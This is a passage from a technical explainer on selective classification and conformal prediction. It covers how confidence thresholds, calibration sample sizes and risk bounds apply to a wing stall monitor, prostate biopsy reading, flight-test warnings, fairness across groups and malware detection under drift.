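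None of these comparisons tests the limit, because the selective risks and the probabilities come from the same bell curves. The limit would hold in the table even if the curves fitted the wing badly.

Calibrated probability estimates are enough to guarantee the error limit when a system applies only a confidence threshold. Adding a typicality test can break the guarantee. Suppose the classifier assigns a probability of 95% to a large group of inputs and is correct on 95% of them, but is correct on 92% of the typical half and 98% of the atypical half. A system with τ = 0.95 that acts only on the typical half will be wrong 8% of the time, although the limit is 5%. A designer should therefore check that the probabilities match observed frequencies among the inputs that pass the typicality test.

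### Why there is a best τ and no best z

Raising τ slightly makes the monitor give up readings whose chance of a correct label is almost exactly τ. For every hundred readings lost at τ = 0.9, accuracy loses ninety correct labels and error loses ten wrong ones. Quality peaks where the loss and the gain balance, which a little calculus puts at

$$\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}=\frac{w\times\text{accuracy}}{1-\text{error}} .$$

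For a good model, accuracy is close to 1 and error close to 0, so the best τ is about w/(w + 1). With w = 10 that is 0.909, and the grid search found 0.908 at 6 metres per second. So the search mostly recovers a preference that the group already expressed by choosing w. In their supplement, Cruz-Camacho and colleagues found numerically, for two bell curves of equal width, that each w has its own best τ. They suggest in the manuscript that a designer whose classes separate well can set τ directly and skip the computationally demanding search.

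The search found no such peak for z. The best value was always the largest on the grid, which was 4 at the two known airspeeds and 0.45 when the airspeed was unknown. This is because a larger z admits readings from the tails of known flight states, and those that also pass the confidence threshold have at least a τ chance of a correct label. When τ is already at its best value, admitting them can only raise quality. As in the blue and red example, no readings come from outside the model, so the typicality test lowers coverage without any measured benefit. The group still advises keeping z small, but the quality formula doesn't support that advice.

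The same pattern appears with image classifiers. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and compared scores for deciding when it should answer. One score was entropy, which measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes. Another combined entropy and the top probability with the image's distance from typical examples of the predicted class. With thresholds chosen to keep selective risk below 5%, coverage was 84.8% with entropy alone and 80.6% with the combined score. All the test images were of the familiar kind, and Gogulapati says the result, from a single training run, has no bearing on unfamiliar ones. Other researchers have proved a general limit on what a system can learn from familiar data alone about when to abstain.

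### Adding readings from outside the model

The missing inputs can go into the calculation by hand. Let ε be the share of readings that come from outside the model, and a the share of those that pass both tests. If the monitor mislabels every outside reading it accepts, then

$$\text{selective risk}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\times\text{error}+\varepsilon a}{(1-\varepsilon)\times\text{coverage}+\varepsilon a},$$

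where error and coverage are the figures for readings from the model's own flight states.

The one-sensor envelope has a selective risk of 0.94% at 20 metres per second. If 5% of readings come from outside, that risk rises to 6.2% when all the outside readings pass and to 1.5% when only a tenth of them do. Coverage, now counting the outside readings, is 94.1% in the first case and 89.6% in the second, so a designer who looked only at coverage would prefer the envelope that lets all the outside readings through.

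A better classifier gives little extra protection when some readings come from outside the model. At 20 metres per second, the two-sensor envelope has about a twentieth of the one-sensor envelope's selective risk on the model's own readings. But if 5% of readings come from outside and all of them are accepted, the risk is 5.5% with two sensors and 6.2% with one. At 6 metres per second, the one-sensor risk would rise from 0.13% to 1.1% if even 1% of readings came from outside.

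Assuming that every accepted outside reading leads to a mistake is pessimistic, since a broken sensor will sometimes support the right answer by chance. If half the accepted outside readings led to mistakes, the 6.2% would be 3.5%. The share of outside readings that are accepted is harder to guess, because it depends on how often a failed sensor gives believable readings.

For one sensor and z = 3, each state's own interval holds 99.7% of its readings, so the typicality test can reduce coverage by at most 0.3% on readings that follow the model. With w = 10, a wrong label lowers quality about as much as losing ten correct ones. The test therefore makes up for the lost coverage if, in every 10,000 readings, it stops about three that would otherwise have passed the confidence threshold and received a wrong label. Sensor failures may be rarer than that over a fleet's whole service, but they come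 in long runs, and during a run nearly every reading is wrong.

### How many cases it takes to check a low risk

To check a selective risk without trusting the model, an engineer has to run the monitor on fresh labelled readings. If the true selective risk is r, the chance that the monitor acts on n independent readings without a mistake is (1 − r)ⁿ. For r = 0.1%, that chance falls to 5% at n = 2,995, so the engineer needs about 3,000 accepted readings with no errors to support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the risk is at most 0.1%.

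Only readings the monitor accepts count towards the total, so at a coverage of 74% the engineer would need about 4,100 readings to get 3,000 accepted ones. Mistakes raise the number of accepted readings required, to roughly 4,700 with one error and 6,300 with two. Even a monitor with a true risk of 0.05%, half the permitted level, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 accepted readings without a mistake.

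The wind-tunnel recordings are too few for this. The model for 20 metres per second covers twelve angles of attack, each with about 91 one-second windows, or about 1,100 readings in total. Even if the monitor acted correctly on all of them, they could not support a claim that the risk is below 0.27%. The group also used these readings to build the bell curves, so they are not fresh test data. The readings are not independent either, because consecutive seconds of one recording share the same tunnel conditions and wing mounting. The group could run a stronger check by repeating the experiment on other days, ideally with another copy of the wing.

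A single selective risk also does not distinguish missed stalls from false alarms. To show that the monitor misses at most 0.1% of the stalls on which it acts, the engineer needs about 3,000 accepted readings from stalled flight, no matter how many come from normal flight.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

The count of 3,000 applies to a threshold fixed in advance. An engineer who tries many thresholds on the same data and keeps the most permissive one that looks safe may have picked one that looks safe only by chance. Geifman and El-Yaniv addressed this problem in 2017. Their method takes a trained classifier, any score that ranks its answers by confidence, a target risk, m calibration examples (labelled cases kept out of training), and δ, the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails.

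1. Sort the calibration examples by confidence and set a trial threshold at the middle one.
2. Count the n examples at or above the threshold and the k mistakes among them.
3. Calculate an upper bound b on the selective risk.
4. If b is below the target, try a lower threshold, and otherwise a higher one. Halve the remaining range each time and stop after about log₂ m trials.

The bound is the solution of

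$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,b^{\,j}(1-b)^{n-j}=\frac{\delta}{\lceil\log_2 m\rceil}.$$

The left side is the chance of seeing k or fewer mistakes if the true risk were b. With no mistakes it is (1 − b)ⁿ, the expression used to get the figure of 3,000. Dividing δ by the number of trials corrects for testing several thresholds. The search halves the range each time, so 5,000 examples need only 13 trials and the correction stays small.

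The confidence score doesn't have to be calibrated. If it ranks the answers badly, the bound still holds but coverage falls. The argument doesn't require bell curves or any other model of the data, so an engineer could use the method to choose τ for the wing from fresh recordings. But the argument does require the calibration examples and the future inputs to be independent draws from the same source.

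Geifman and El-Yaniv tried the method on image classifiers with δ = 0.001. On CIFAR-10, with about 5,000 calibration images and a target error of 1%, the classifier acted on 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. On ImageNet, which is much larger and has a thousand classes, they reported a guaranteed error of 2% at almost 60% coverage, counting an answer as right if the correct class was among the network's top five.

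However, the published bounds are too low for the stated confidence. For the 1% target on CIFAR-10, the calibration figures imply about 31 mistakes among 3,911 accepted images. The equation then gives a bound of about 1.5%, but the table lists 0.99%. A bound of 0.99% would hold with less than 90% confidence, even for a single threshold fixed in advance. By the same calculation, the 2% bound for ImageNet should be about 2.3%. The theorem and the errors measured on the test images are unaffected, but anyone who wants 99.9% confidence has to accept a higher bound or lower coverage than the tables list.

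### Later methods and small samples

Researchers still use the 2017 algorithm. For example, *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies it to software that identifies molecules from mass spectra. Much of the later work aims to reduce the penalty for looking at several thresholds. *Learn then Test* (2021) treats each threshold as a hypothesis that the risk is too high, and keeps the thresholds for which the calibration data reject that hypothesis. If the engineer fixes the order of the tests beforehand and stops at the first failure, each test can use the full δ. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) combines this with the exact binomial bound. It reports that this bound is about twice as tight as Hoeffding's, a common approximation, when mistakes are rare.

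*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) avoids the penalty by choosing the threshold on one set of examples and calculating the bound on another. This makes each set smaller, and only 12 of the paper's 20 ways of dividing the data produced a guarantee.

Small calibration samples are a problem for all these methods. Gogulapati certified 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size at once, with a risk target of 5% and calibration sets of 250, 500 and 1,000 images. With entropy as the score, coverage was 70.8%, 80.6% and 84.8%, respectively. With 250 images, no threshold could be certified for the score that included distance, so the system would have had to abstain on every input. With 1,000 images, the measured risk for entropy was only 2.05%, well below the 5% target, which shows that the bound is cautious and reduces coverage.

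Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, worked out the smallest sample that can ever succeed. With G thresholds under test, a target risk α and a failure chance δ, the number of accepted cases without an error must be at least

$$\frac{\ln(G/\delta)}{-\ln(1-\alpha)} .$$

For one threshold, α = 0.1% and δ = 5%, this gives the 2,995 cases above. Testing twenty thresholds doubles the requirement to 5,989 cases. Balaji's experiments checked seven language models' answers to school mathematics problems, with 67 to 158 calibration problems per model. With so few problems, fixed-order testing fails if it starts at the strictest threshold, which accepts too few answers to prove anything. Balaji instead starts at the first threshold that accepts enough answers. When the target error rate was three quarters of the model's ordinary rate, this raised average coverage from 5% to 16%.

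Balaji also identifies a weakness in the guarantee. It limits the chance of failure across all the calibration samples an engineer might have drawn, and samples that produce no usable threshold count as successes. If a method seldom produces a threshold, most of the ones it does produce can be wrong without violating the guarantee. In a simulation with known risks, one setting yielded a threshold in only 0.4% of samples, and 69% of those thresholds exceeded the target risk. The excess was usually small, with a median between 4% and 12% of the target in nearly all settings. Before relying on a threshold, an engineer should still check how often the method produces one from samples of the same size.

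Some newer methods give a weaker guarantee. *LEC* (2025) controls the error among accepted answers on average over possible calibration samples and new cases, with no high-probability guarantee for the particular threshold the engineer ends up with. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) addresses the problem that selective risk can go up or down as the threshold rises. It derives its bound from how little the chosen threshold's performance changes when the sample gains one example. For stall detection, *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) may be the most relevant, because it controls both kinds of error at once among the cases on which the classifier acts, a problem Geifman and El-Yaniv had left open.

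A larger calibration sample doesn't help if the inputs later change. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) warns that users may mistake a target error for a guarantee when no bound supports the threshold, and that even a proper bound holds only if new signals resemble the calibration signals. Balaji measured the effect by applying thresholds set on one group of problems to another. The risk exceeded the target in 40 of 45 cases where the new problems were harder, and in none of 27 where they were easier. A threshold certified in the wind tunnel could fail in the same way in flight.

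## Prostate biopsies and flight tests with thresholds set from past cases

The wing's typicality test assumes that sensor readings are normally distributed. Conformal prediction does not make that assumption. It ranks each new case among calibration data, which are past cases whose true labels are known, and returns the set of labels that the ranking could not rule out. It works with any classifier.

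### Ranking a new case among old ones

The method needs a nonconformity score, a number that is high when a label fits an input badly. A common choice is one minus the classifier's probability for that label. Gazin, Heller and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control*, give the standard formula for turning the score into a p-value. To test a label, compare the new case with the n calibration cases that truly have that label:

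$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one}}{n+1}.$$

The label stays in the set if its p-value is greater than the error level α, which the designer chooses in advance.

Suppose a hospital calibrates a classifier on 19 cancers and 19 benign biopsies, and the classifier gives a new biopsy a 40% probability of cancer. The score for "cancer" is 0.6. If two of the 19 cancers scored 0.6 or higher, the p-value for "cancer" is 3/20, or 15%. The score for "benign" is 0.4. If none of the 19 benign biopsies scored 0.4 or higher, the p-value for "benign" is 1/20, or 5%.

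| Error level | Labels in the set | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | cancer, benign | abstains |
| 10% | cancer | acts: cancer |
| 20% | none | abstains |

At an error level of 10%, the answer is "cancer" even though the classifier gave cancer the lower probability. This is because cancers in the calibration data sometimes get a probability this low, while benign biopsies hardly ever get a cancer probability this high. The p-values are not the probabilities of the labels and need not add up to one.

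The guarantee follows from the ranking. If the new biopsy is a cancer from the same source as the 19 known ones, its score is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks. At an error level of 10%, the method drops "cancer" only when the score is one of the two highest, which happens one time in ten. The guarantee holds even if the classifier's probabilities are inaccurate, whereas the wing's 1 - τ limit depends on accurate ones. A poor classifier also meets the guarantee, but it returns more sets with several labels.

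Small samples limit the choice of error level. The lowest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which is 5% in the example. At any error level below 5%, the method cannot rule anything out.

### What an empty set means

In the usual interpretation, which resembles a safety envelope, a set with one label permits action, a set with several labels means that the input is ambiguous, and an empty set means that the input is unlike every known class. Whether this interpretation is right depends on the score used to build the sets.

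For the same blue and red curves, the score can be the distance from a class's mean in standard deviations. With plenty of calibration data and an error level of 5%, the set includes a class if the input lies within about two standard deviations of its mean. The set contains only red at x = 5, both classes at x = 1.3 and neither at x = -10, which agrees with the two-test envelope. The two methods can disagree at x = 2.1, where the set contains only red because the input lies slightly too far from blue's mean. Blue still has a probability of 16% there, so a 90% confidence threshold would have stopped that input.

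If the score is one minus the probability, the method no longer tests whether the input is typical, so it acts on x = -10, just as a confidence threshold alone would.

When there are only two classes, an empty set under this score is a sign of ambiguity. The method keeps each label whose probability reaches its cut-off. If the two cut-offs add up to less than 100%, inputs with probabilities in the middle keep both labels, and if they add up to more than 100%, such inputs keep neither. At any one error level, the method can therefore return two-label sets or empty sets, but never some of each. An empty set means only that the highest p-value, which malware researchers call credibility and use as a score of its own, is no greater than the error level.

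### Reading prostate biopsies

Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, added conformal prediction to a system that looks for cancer in digitized prostate biopsies. The biopsies came from a screening trial of men aged 50 to 69 in Stockholm. The researchers trained neural networks on 6,951 biopsies and kept 837 for calibration. They based the score on the class probability, calibrated cancer and benign tissue separately, and set the error level at 0.1%. Biopsies that did not receive exactly one label would go to a pathologist.

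| Test biopsies | Errors, AI alone | Errors with conformal prediction | Flagged for a pathologist | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 794 from the same laboratory and scanners | 14 (2%) | 1 (0.1%) | 175 (22%) | 78% | 0.2% |
| 179 with unusual tissue | 44 (25%) | 3 (2%) | 143 (80%) | 20% | 8% |

On ordinary tissue the system made 13 fewer errors and flagged 175 biopsies, or about 13 for each error avoided. It flagged 28% of the benign biopsies and 14% of the cancers. Its one error was labelling a cancer benign.

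The calibration data are too few for an error level of 0.1%. They include 366 cancers and 471 benign biopsies, so the standard formula cannot give a p-value below 0.27% for "cancer" or 0.21% for "benign", and it would keep both labels for every biopsy. Olsson and colleagues describe the p-value as the plain proportion of calibration cases with more extreme scores, which can be zero. If their software works that way, it drops "cancer" when a biopsy fits that label worse than all 366 known cancers do. This will happen to about one in 367 real cancers, and the test missed one cancer in 354, which is consistent with that rate. The data therefore support a confidence of about 99.7% for cancers, and even that figure assumes the biopsies are independent, although the 837 came from only 123 men.

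The unusual tissue included 108 benign biopsies that resemble cancer. The system flagged 106 of them and labelled the other two as cancer, so it cleared none. It acted on 36 biopsies and mislabelled three, a far higher rate than the error level suggests. The 33 it labelled correctly were all cancers.

None of the sets was empty, even for tissue that was rare or absent in the networks' training data. With two classes and this score, empty sets could not occur once some sets contained both labels. The system flagged unusual tissue only where the networks' probabilities were uncertain, and it acted where they were confident. Both false alarms were Cowper's glands, which are normal structures. The AI alone had classified five of the six examples as cancer.

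### New scanners and new laboratories

The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the calibration data. Olsson and colleagues tested this by training the system on images from one make of scanner and giving it 449 slides from another. At every error level they chose, the sets missed the true label more often than that level allowed. The guarantee also failed on slides from two other laboratories, at the Karolinska University Hospital and in Stavanger, Norway.

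The researchers suggest using such failures as an alarm. They compared results on the new slides with those on the calibration slides, and a standard statistical test needed 49 slides to detect the new scanner and 10 and 12 to detect the two new laboratories. In effect, this tests whether a whole hospital's slides are typical. It can show that the system needs recalibrating, but it can't pick out one strange biopsy in an ordinary batch. The review *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* recommends that laboratories check how AI systems perform after any change in scanners, staining, software or patients.

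More recent work on cervical smears gives further reason to doubt that conformal prediction can detect unfamiliar images. In *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, Hagos, Suutala and colleagues (2026) trained three networks on smears from a hospital in rural Kenya. The networks sorted small image tiles into normal cells, low-grade changes, high-grade changes and artefacts. Four experts had each labelled all 438 test tiles, so the researchers could compare the prediction sets with the experts' disagreements.

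They tried three scores at an error level of 5%. With one minus the probability, the sets missed the experts' majority label on 7% to 11% of tiles, depending on the network. With the other two scores, which add up the probabilities from the most likely label downwards, the sets missed it on 2% to 6%. The test tiles came from different smears than the calibration tiles. High-grade changes made up about 9% of the test tiles but less than 4% of the calibration tiles, which may explain some of the excess over 5%.

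Hagos and colleagues then gave the networks images of bone marrow, which they had not been trained on. The sets should have grown, but did so for only one of the three networks. When the researchers added noise to the cervical images, the sets again grew for only one network, a different one. The sets reflected ambiguity better, since their size often matched the number of different labels the experts had given. Empty sets did not help detect unusual images. At an error level of 20%, the simplest score returned an average of 0.92 to 0.95 labels per tile, so at least one set in twenty was empty even though every tile was an ordinary cervical image.

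### Warning a test pilot

Test pilots need to know when to abort a manoeuvre in an aircraft whose behaviour engineers know only roughly. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) describe a monitor they built to warn pilots a quarter of a second before the aircraft exceeds a safety limit.

The researchers simulated a manoeuvre in which the pilot applies the rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second. Each simulated aircraft had randomly drawn characteristics. They counted a flight as unsafe if its sideways acceleration reached half the acceleration of gravity, and ran simulations until they had 50 unsafe flights. The monitor works in three steps.

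1. A linear model takes the last three readings, which are 0.05 seconds apart, and predicts the aircraft's state a quarter of a second later.
2. A nearest-neighbour classifier compares the predicted state y with the predicted states from simulated flights. Its score is the squared distance to the nearest unsafe state minus the squared distance to the nearest safe one, so a low score means danger:

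$$s(y)=\min_{u\,\in\,\text{unsafe}}\lVert y-u\rVert^2-\min_{v\,\in\,\text{safe}}\lVert y-v\rVert^2 .$$

3. The monitor alerts the pilot if the score is at or below a threshold. To set it, the researchers score each of the 50 unsafe flights against the other 49 and the safe flights, then sort the results.

For a permitted miss rate of 10%, the threshold is the 46th lowest of the 50 unsafe flights' scores. A new unsafe flight is equally likely to fall into any of 51 places in the ranking, and only five lie above the threshold, so the monitor misses at most 5 in 51. With 50 unsafe flights, the lowest miss rate that can be guaranteed is 1 in 51, or about 2%, unless the monitor sounds the alarm all the time.

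The monitor also shows the pilot a p-value that rises with danger, which Feldman and colleagues call a measure of risk. A value of 30% means that about 30% of flights on the verge of exceeding the limit look at least as safe as this one, not that this flight has a 30% chance of exceeding it.

The researchers built ten such monitors and tested them on 500 simulated flights. The average miss rate stayed below the permitted level. The method does not limit false alarms, so the researchers compared its false alarms with those of four alternatives. Their monitor let more safe flights finish without an alarm than did three of the alternatives: a version without the prediction step, a version that compressed the readings with a standard statistical technique, and a rule based on the current sideways acceleration. The fourth, a rule based on the predicted sideways acceleration, let even more safe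 flights finish without an alarm.

That winning rule uses the safety limit directly, while the nearest-neighbour classifier has to learn it from examples. Feldman and colleagues argue that real limits may depend on a long structural analysis that no one can run in flight, in which case the simpler rule could not be used. They have not yet tested the monitor on a limit of that kind, so its main advantage remains unproven. A quarter-second warning is also close to a person's reaction time, so the pilot would have almost no time to act.

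The guarantee applies only if the real aircraft is another draw from the simulated range, and the monitor has no typicality test to detect an aircraft outside that range. The difference between the two squared distances can grow without limit far from all the simulated flights, so a state that no simulation reached can get a very safe score if its nearest neighbour is a safe flight.

### Drawing the safe region from past cases

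Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Safety Regions Via Finite Families of Scalable Classifiers*, use ranked calibration cases to draw the envelope itself. They start with a classifier that divides inputs into safe and unsafe, and add an adjustable number that shrinks the safe region as it increases. Each unsafe calibration case leaves the region at some value of this number. Sorting these values shows how far to shrink the region so that only a few unsafe cases remain inside. With probability at least 1 - δ, the result satisfies

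$$P(\text{unsafe and inside the region})\le\varepsilon .$$

The δ makes this guarantee stronger than conformal prediction's, which holds only on average over the calibration samples a designer might have drawn. The stronger guarantee also requires far more data. For ε = 1% and a δ of one in a million, the formula that Carlevaro and colleagues use requires 10,320 calibration cases and leaves at most 51 unsafe ones inside the region. Conformal prediction can start to rule out a class at an error level of 1% with 99 cases of that class.

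The researchers tested their method on simulated platoons of vehicles driving close together. The leading vehicle brakes, and the region should contain the conditions in which no vehicle behind it collides. They set ε to 1% and built 27 regions, using three kinds of classifier with nine settings each. In 15 of the 27, the reported collision rate was 2% or more, and the highest was 4%. The sample sizes correspond to a δ of one in a million, so an unlucky calibration sample is not a plausible explanation for these rates. The reported rates may be shares of the runs inside each region, and the theorem doesn't limit those shares.

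### Errors collect in the cases acted on

Carlevaro and colleagues describe their limit, ε, as a bound on the probability that an input is unsafe given that it is inside the region, but their formula bounds the probability that an input is both inside the region and unsafe. If the region holds a tenth of all inputs and ε is 1%, up to 10% of the inputs inside it may be unsafe.

Conformal prediction has the same weakness. Suppose there are two classes, the error level is 5%, and half the cases get a single label while the other half get both. A set with both labels always contains the true one, so every error falls among the single-label cases, and up to 10% of those may be wrong. If the system acts only on single-label sets, then

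$$\text{selective risk}\le\frac{\alpha}{\text{coverage}} .$$

In the biopsy study, Olsson and colleagues also had the system grade 354 cancers on a five-point scale. With the error level set at 20%, it gave a single correct grade for 132 cancers and made 62 errors. For the rest, it gave either no grade or several grades including the right one. If all 62 errors were single grades, 32% of its single-grade answers were wrong, compared with the 20% error level. Some of the errors may have been sets of several wrong grades, which would lower the 32% figure.

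Statisticians have worked out corrections. One method from Gazin and colleagues builds each set at a stricter level, namely the target multiplied by the share of cases selected. If the system acts on half the cases and the target is 5%, it uses a level of 2.5%. Solomon, Roquain and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach*, instead count errors only among the calibration cases on which the system would have acted. One version of their method looks for the most permissive rule that satisfies

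$$\frac{1+\text{errors among cases acted on}}{1+\text{cases acted on}}\le\alpha .$$

For a target of 5%, 19 calibration cases without an error are enough, but this limits the error rate only on average over calibration samples. Showing with 95% confidence that one fixed threshold meets the target would take 59 error-free cases. For a system that either acts or abstains, limiting selective risk directly, as Geifman and El-Yaniv do, is simpler than building prediction sets first. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) instead chooses the score so that more sets contain a single label. This raises coverage, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

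*Bayes with No Shame* (2026) explains why a patient cannot have a guarantee that holds for their own biopsy, even if they would prefer one. Without further assumptions about the data, a method that guaranteed the error level for every possible input would have to return useless sets.

### Calibrating only once

A hospital usually calibrates a system once and then uses it on many patients, so the system's error rate depends on which cases happened to be in that one calibration sample. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, measured this effect on microscope images of colon tissue. They set the error level at 10% and calibrated the same classifier many times on different samples. With ten calibration images, 19% of the calibrations produced prediction sets that missed the true label more than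 15% of the time. With 200 images, none did.

The 19% is close to what the theory predicts. With ten cases and an error level of 10%, the cut-off is the highest of the ten scores. The method misses more than 15% of new cases if all ten scores fall in the lowest 85% of scores, which has a chance of 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. With larger samples, the error rate rarely exceeds the target by much, but it often exceeds it slightly. According to *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026), a sample of 500 still has a 48% chance of giving an error rate above 10%.

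Because each class is calibrated separately, the method will drop the label "cancer" from the same share of cancers even if they become more common, as long as they still look the same. The wing study's equal prior probabilities don't provide this protection. But as cancer becomes more common, a larger share of the system's benign results will be wrong. Suppose the system calls 1% of cancers and 72% of benign biopsies benign. If a tenth of biopsies contain cancer, about 0.15% of the benign results are wrong. If half do, about 1.4% are wrong.

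### Abstention can widen gaps between groups

Abstaining on doubtful cases usually raises average accuracy, but accuracy for some groups may rise little or even fall. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied five datasets in which classifiers tend to learn a shortcut. In one, the task is to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed or treated yet.

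The researchers raised the confidence threshold and measured accuracy on the remaining cases. In one dataset, the classifier had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and words such as "not" provided the shortcut. When it answered only half the questions, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst group, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. In a dataset of face photographs, the classifier had to identify hair colour, and gender provided the shortcut. Accuracy in the worst group fell as the classifier abstained more. Results were mixed for the X-rays and the other two datasets.

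Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is the classifier's confidence, counted as negative when its answer is wrong. A confidence threshold removes the cases with margins near zero. Suppose the margins in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In a group with a mean margin of 1.5, the classifier is right 93% of the time, and a threshold of 1 raises this to 99%. In a group with a mean of -0.25, it is right 40% of the time, and the same threshold lowers this to 32%, because the group has more confident wrong answers than confident right ones.

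The classifiers also did worse for the worst group than a reference that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but chose them at random, regardless of group. Training the network to be about equally accurate across groups helped considerably, and abstention then improved accuracy in every group. That training requires group labels, which a hospital may not have.

Conformal prediction can offer a separate guarantee for each group if the designer calibrates on each group's own cases. *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026) reports that Lu and colleagues did this for images of skin conditions, and that the prediction sets met the target in every demographic group. Calibrating by class, as in the biopsy study, controls the error rate among cancers as a whole, but that rate could still be much higher in one group of patients than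 in another.

Groups with equal error guarantees can still have unequal selective risk, which is the error rate among cases that get a single label. With an error level of 5% in both groups, selective risk can reach 5.6% in a group where 90% of cases get a single label, and 20% in a group where only 25% do. The second group also waits for a human decision far more often. *Beyond Procedure* (2026) points out that each group's actual error rate is more variable because its calibration sample is smaller than the whole.

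In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave people prediction sets to help them make decisions. Sets with an equal guarantee for every group led to larger differences between groups in the final decisions than ordinary conformal sets did. The researchers propose equalizing the average set size across groups instead, which reduced the differences in their experiments. For a system that acts alone on single-label sets, a designer would do better to limit selective risk within each group, which requires a full-sized calibration sample from each group.

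## Malware detection as software changes over the years

A conformal guarantee holds only while new cases resemble the calibration data, and in malware detection they resemble it less over time. Malware authors keep changing their programs because they make money by avoiding detection, and honest developers change theirs too. Security researchers call the result concept drift. They use conformal p-values to spot predictions that drift has made unreliable, rather than relying on the guarantee.

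### Credibility and confidence

The two scores they use come from *Transduction with Confidence and Credibility* (Saunders, Gammerman and Vovk, 1999). Each class gets a p-value, which ranks how badly the new input fits that class against how badly past examples fit their own classes. Credibility is the highest p-value, and confidence is one minus the second highest. Low credibility means the input fits no class well, and high confidence means every class except the best-fitting one fits badly. This confidence is not a class probability, so it differs from the quantity the wing study compares with τ.

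Suppose an app store calculates both p-values for three new apps.

| App | p-value for malicious | p-value for benign | Credibility | Confidence | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.5% | 60% | 99.5% | ordinary malware |
| B | 3% | 0.5% | 3% | 99.5% | unlike both classes |
| C | 45% | 40% | 45% | 60% | fits both classes |

A system that looked only at confidence would treat A and B alike. In fact, low credibility forces confidence up. The second-highest p-value can't exceed the highest, so

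$$\text{confidence}\;\ge\;1-\text{credibility}.$$

The stranger the input, the less its high confidence means.

Saunders and colleagues saw this with handwritten digits. They trained a classifier on 500 digits to tell eights from the rest and tested it on 100 more. It made three mistakes, with confidence of 95%, 96% and 99%, and credibility of 4.6%, 4.5% and 0.8%. They proposed rejecting predictions with low credibility, and setting the cut-off higher where mistakes do more harm. They report scores only for the three mistakes, so we can't tell how many correct answers a 5% cut-off would also have rejected.

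### How Transcend and Transcendent reject an app

In *Transcend*, Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues (2017) applied these scores to malware, aiming to detect that a classifier was ageing before its performance fell. An existing classifier assigns the labels, and Transcend only accepts or rejects each one. In *Transcending Transcend*, Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) reworked the method as Transcendent and released the code.

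The main test used Drebin, a classifier for Android apps. Drebin records which features an app has, such as permissions and web addresses, and separates benign from malicious apps with a linear boundary.

1. Score each calibration app by its closeness to the boundary. The closer the app, the worse it fits its class.
2. Let the classifier label the new app. Its credibility is the share of calibration apps in that class that lie at least as close to the boundary. Its confidence is one minus the p-value for the other class.
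3. Choose a credibility threshold for each class. The program draws up to 100,000 random pairs of thresholds and keeps the pair that gives the best results on accepted calibration apps while rejecting fewer than 15%.
4. Accept the new label if its credibility reaches the threshold for that class. Otherwise, reject it.

Like the probability-based score in the biopsy study, the score in step 1 does not test whether an input is typical. An app far from the decision boundary on the benign side gets high credibility even if it looks nothing like earlier benign apps.

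To keep the calibration apps out of training, Transcend retrained the classifier once for every training app, which Barbero and colleagues estimate would have taken 1.9 years of processor time on their data. They tried three faster versions. The first leaves out a tenth of the apps at a time and pools the scores, which took 46 hours of processor time. The second sets aside a single calibration set and took 11.5 hours. The third trains ten classifiers, each calibrated on a different tenth of the data, and accepts a label if most of them do. It took about 36 hours.

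A rejected app goes into quarantine, where analysts can inspect and label it, or the company can pass it to slower automated tests. Barbero and colleagues also suggest milder actions for some uses. For example, if a classifier labels an account as fake but the prediction fails the threshold, the owner could solve a short puzzle at the next login. If the prediction passes, the owner would have to prove their identity.

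### Five years of Android apps

Jordaney and colleagues simulated drift by joining two collections of apps. Barbero and colleagues found that, on a standard measure of distance between distributions, the training and test malware in that experiment were more than three times as far apart as in their own data. Drifting apps were therefore easier to spot than they would be in practice.

The new test used 232,848 benign and 26,387 malicious apps from January 2014 to December 2018. The researchers trained and calibrated on 2014 and then ran the system for 48 months without retraining. They measured performance with F1, which combines missed malware and false alarms:

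$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{malware caught}}{2\times\text{malware caught}+\text{false alarms}+\text{malware missed}}.$$

The table gives the average over the 48 months, where 1 is perfect.

| Apps and rejection rule | Pooled | Single set | Vote of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| All apps, no rejection | 0.480 | 0.440 | 0.483 |
| Accepted, credibility alone | 0.829 | 0.762 | 0.950 |
| Accepted, credibility and confidence | 0.822 | 0.887 | 0.962 |
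| Accepted, class probability | 0.531 | 0.388 | 0.532 |
| Rejected, credibility alone | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.064 |

Without rejection, the classifier became worse than random guessing in less than a year. With credibility thresholds, the pooled and single-set versions kept F1 above 0.8 on accepted apps for two years.

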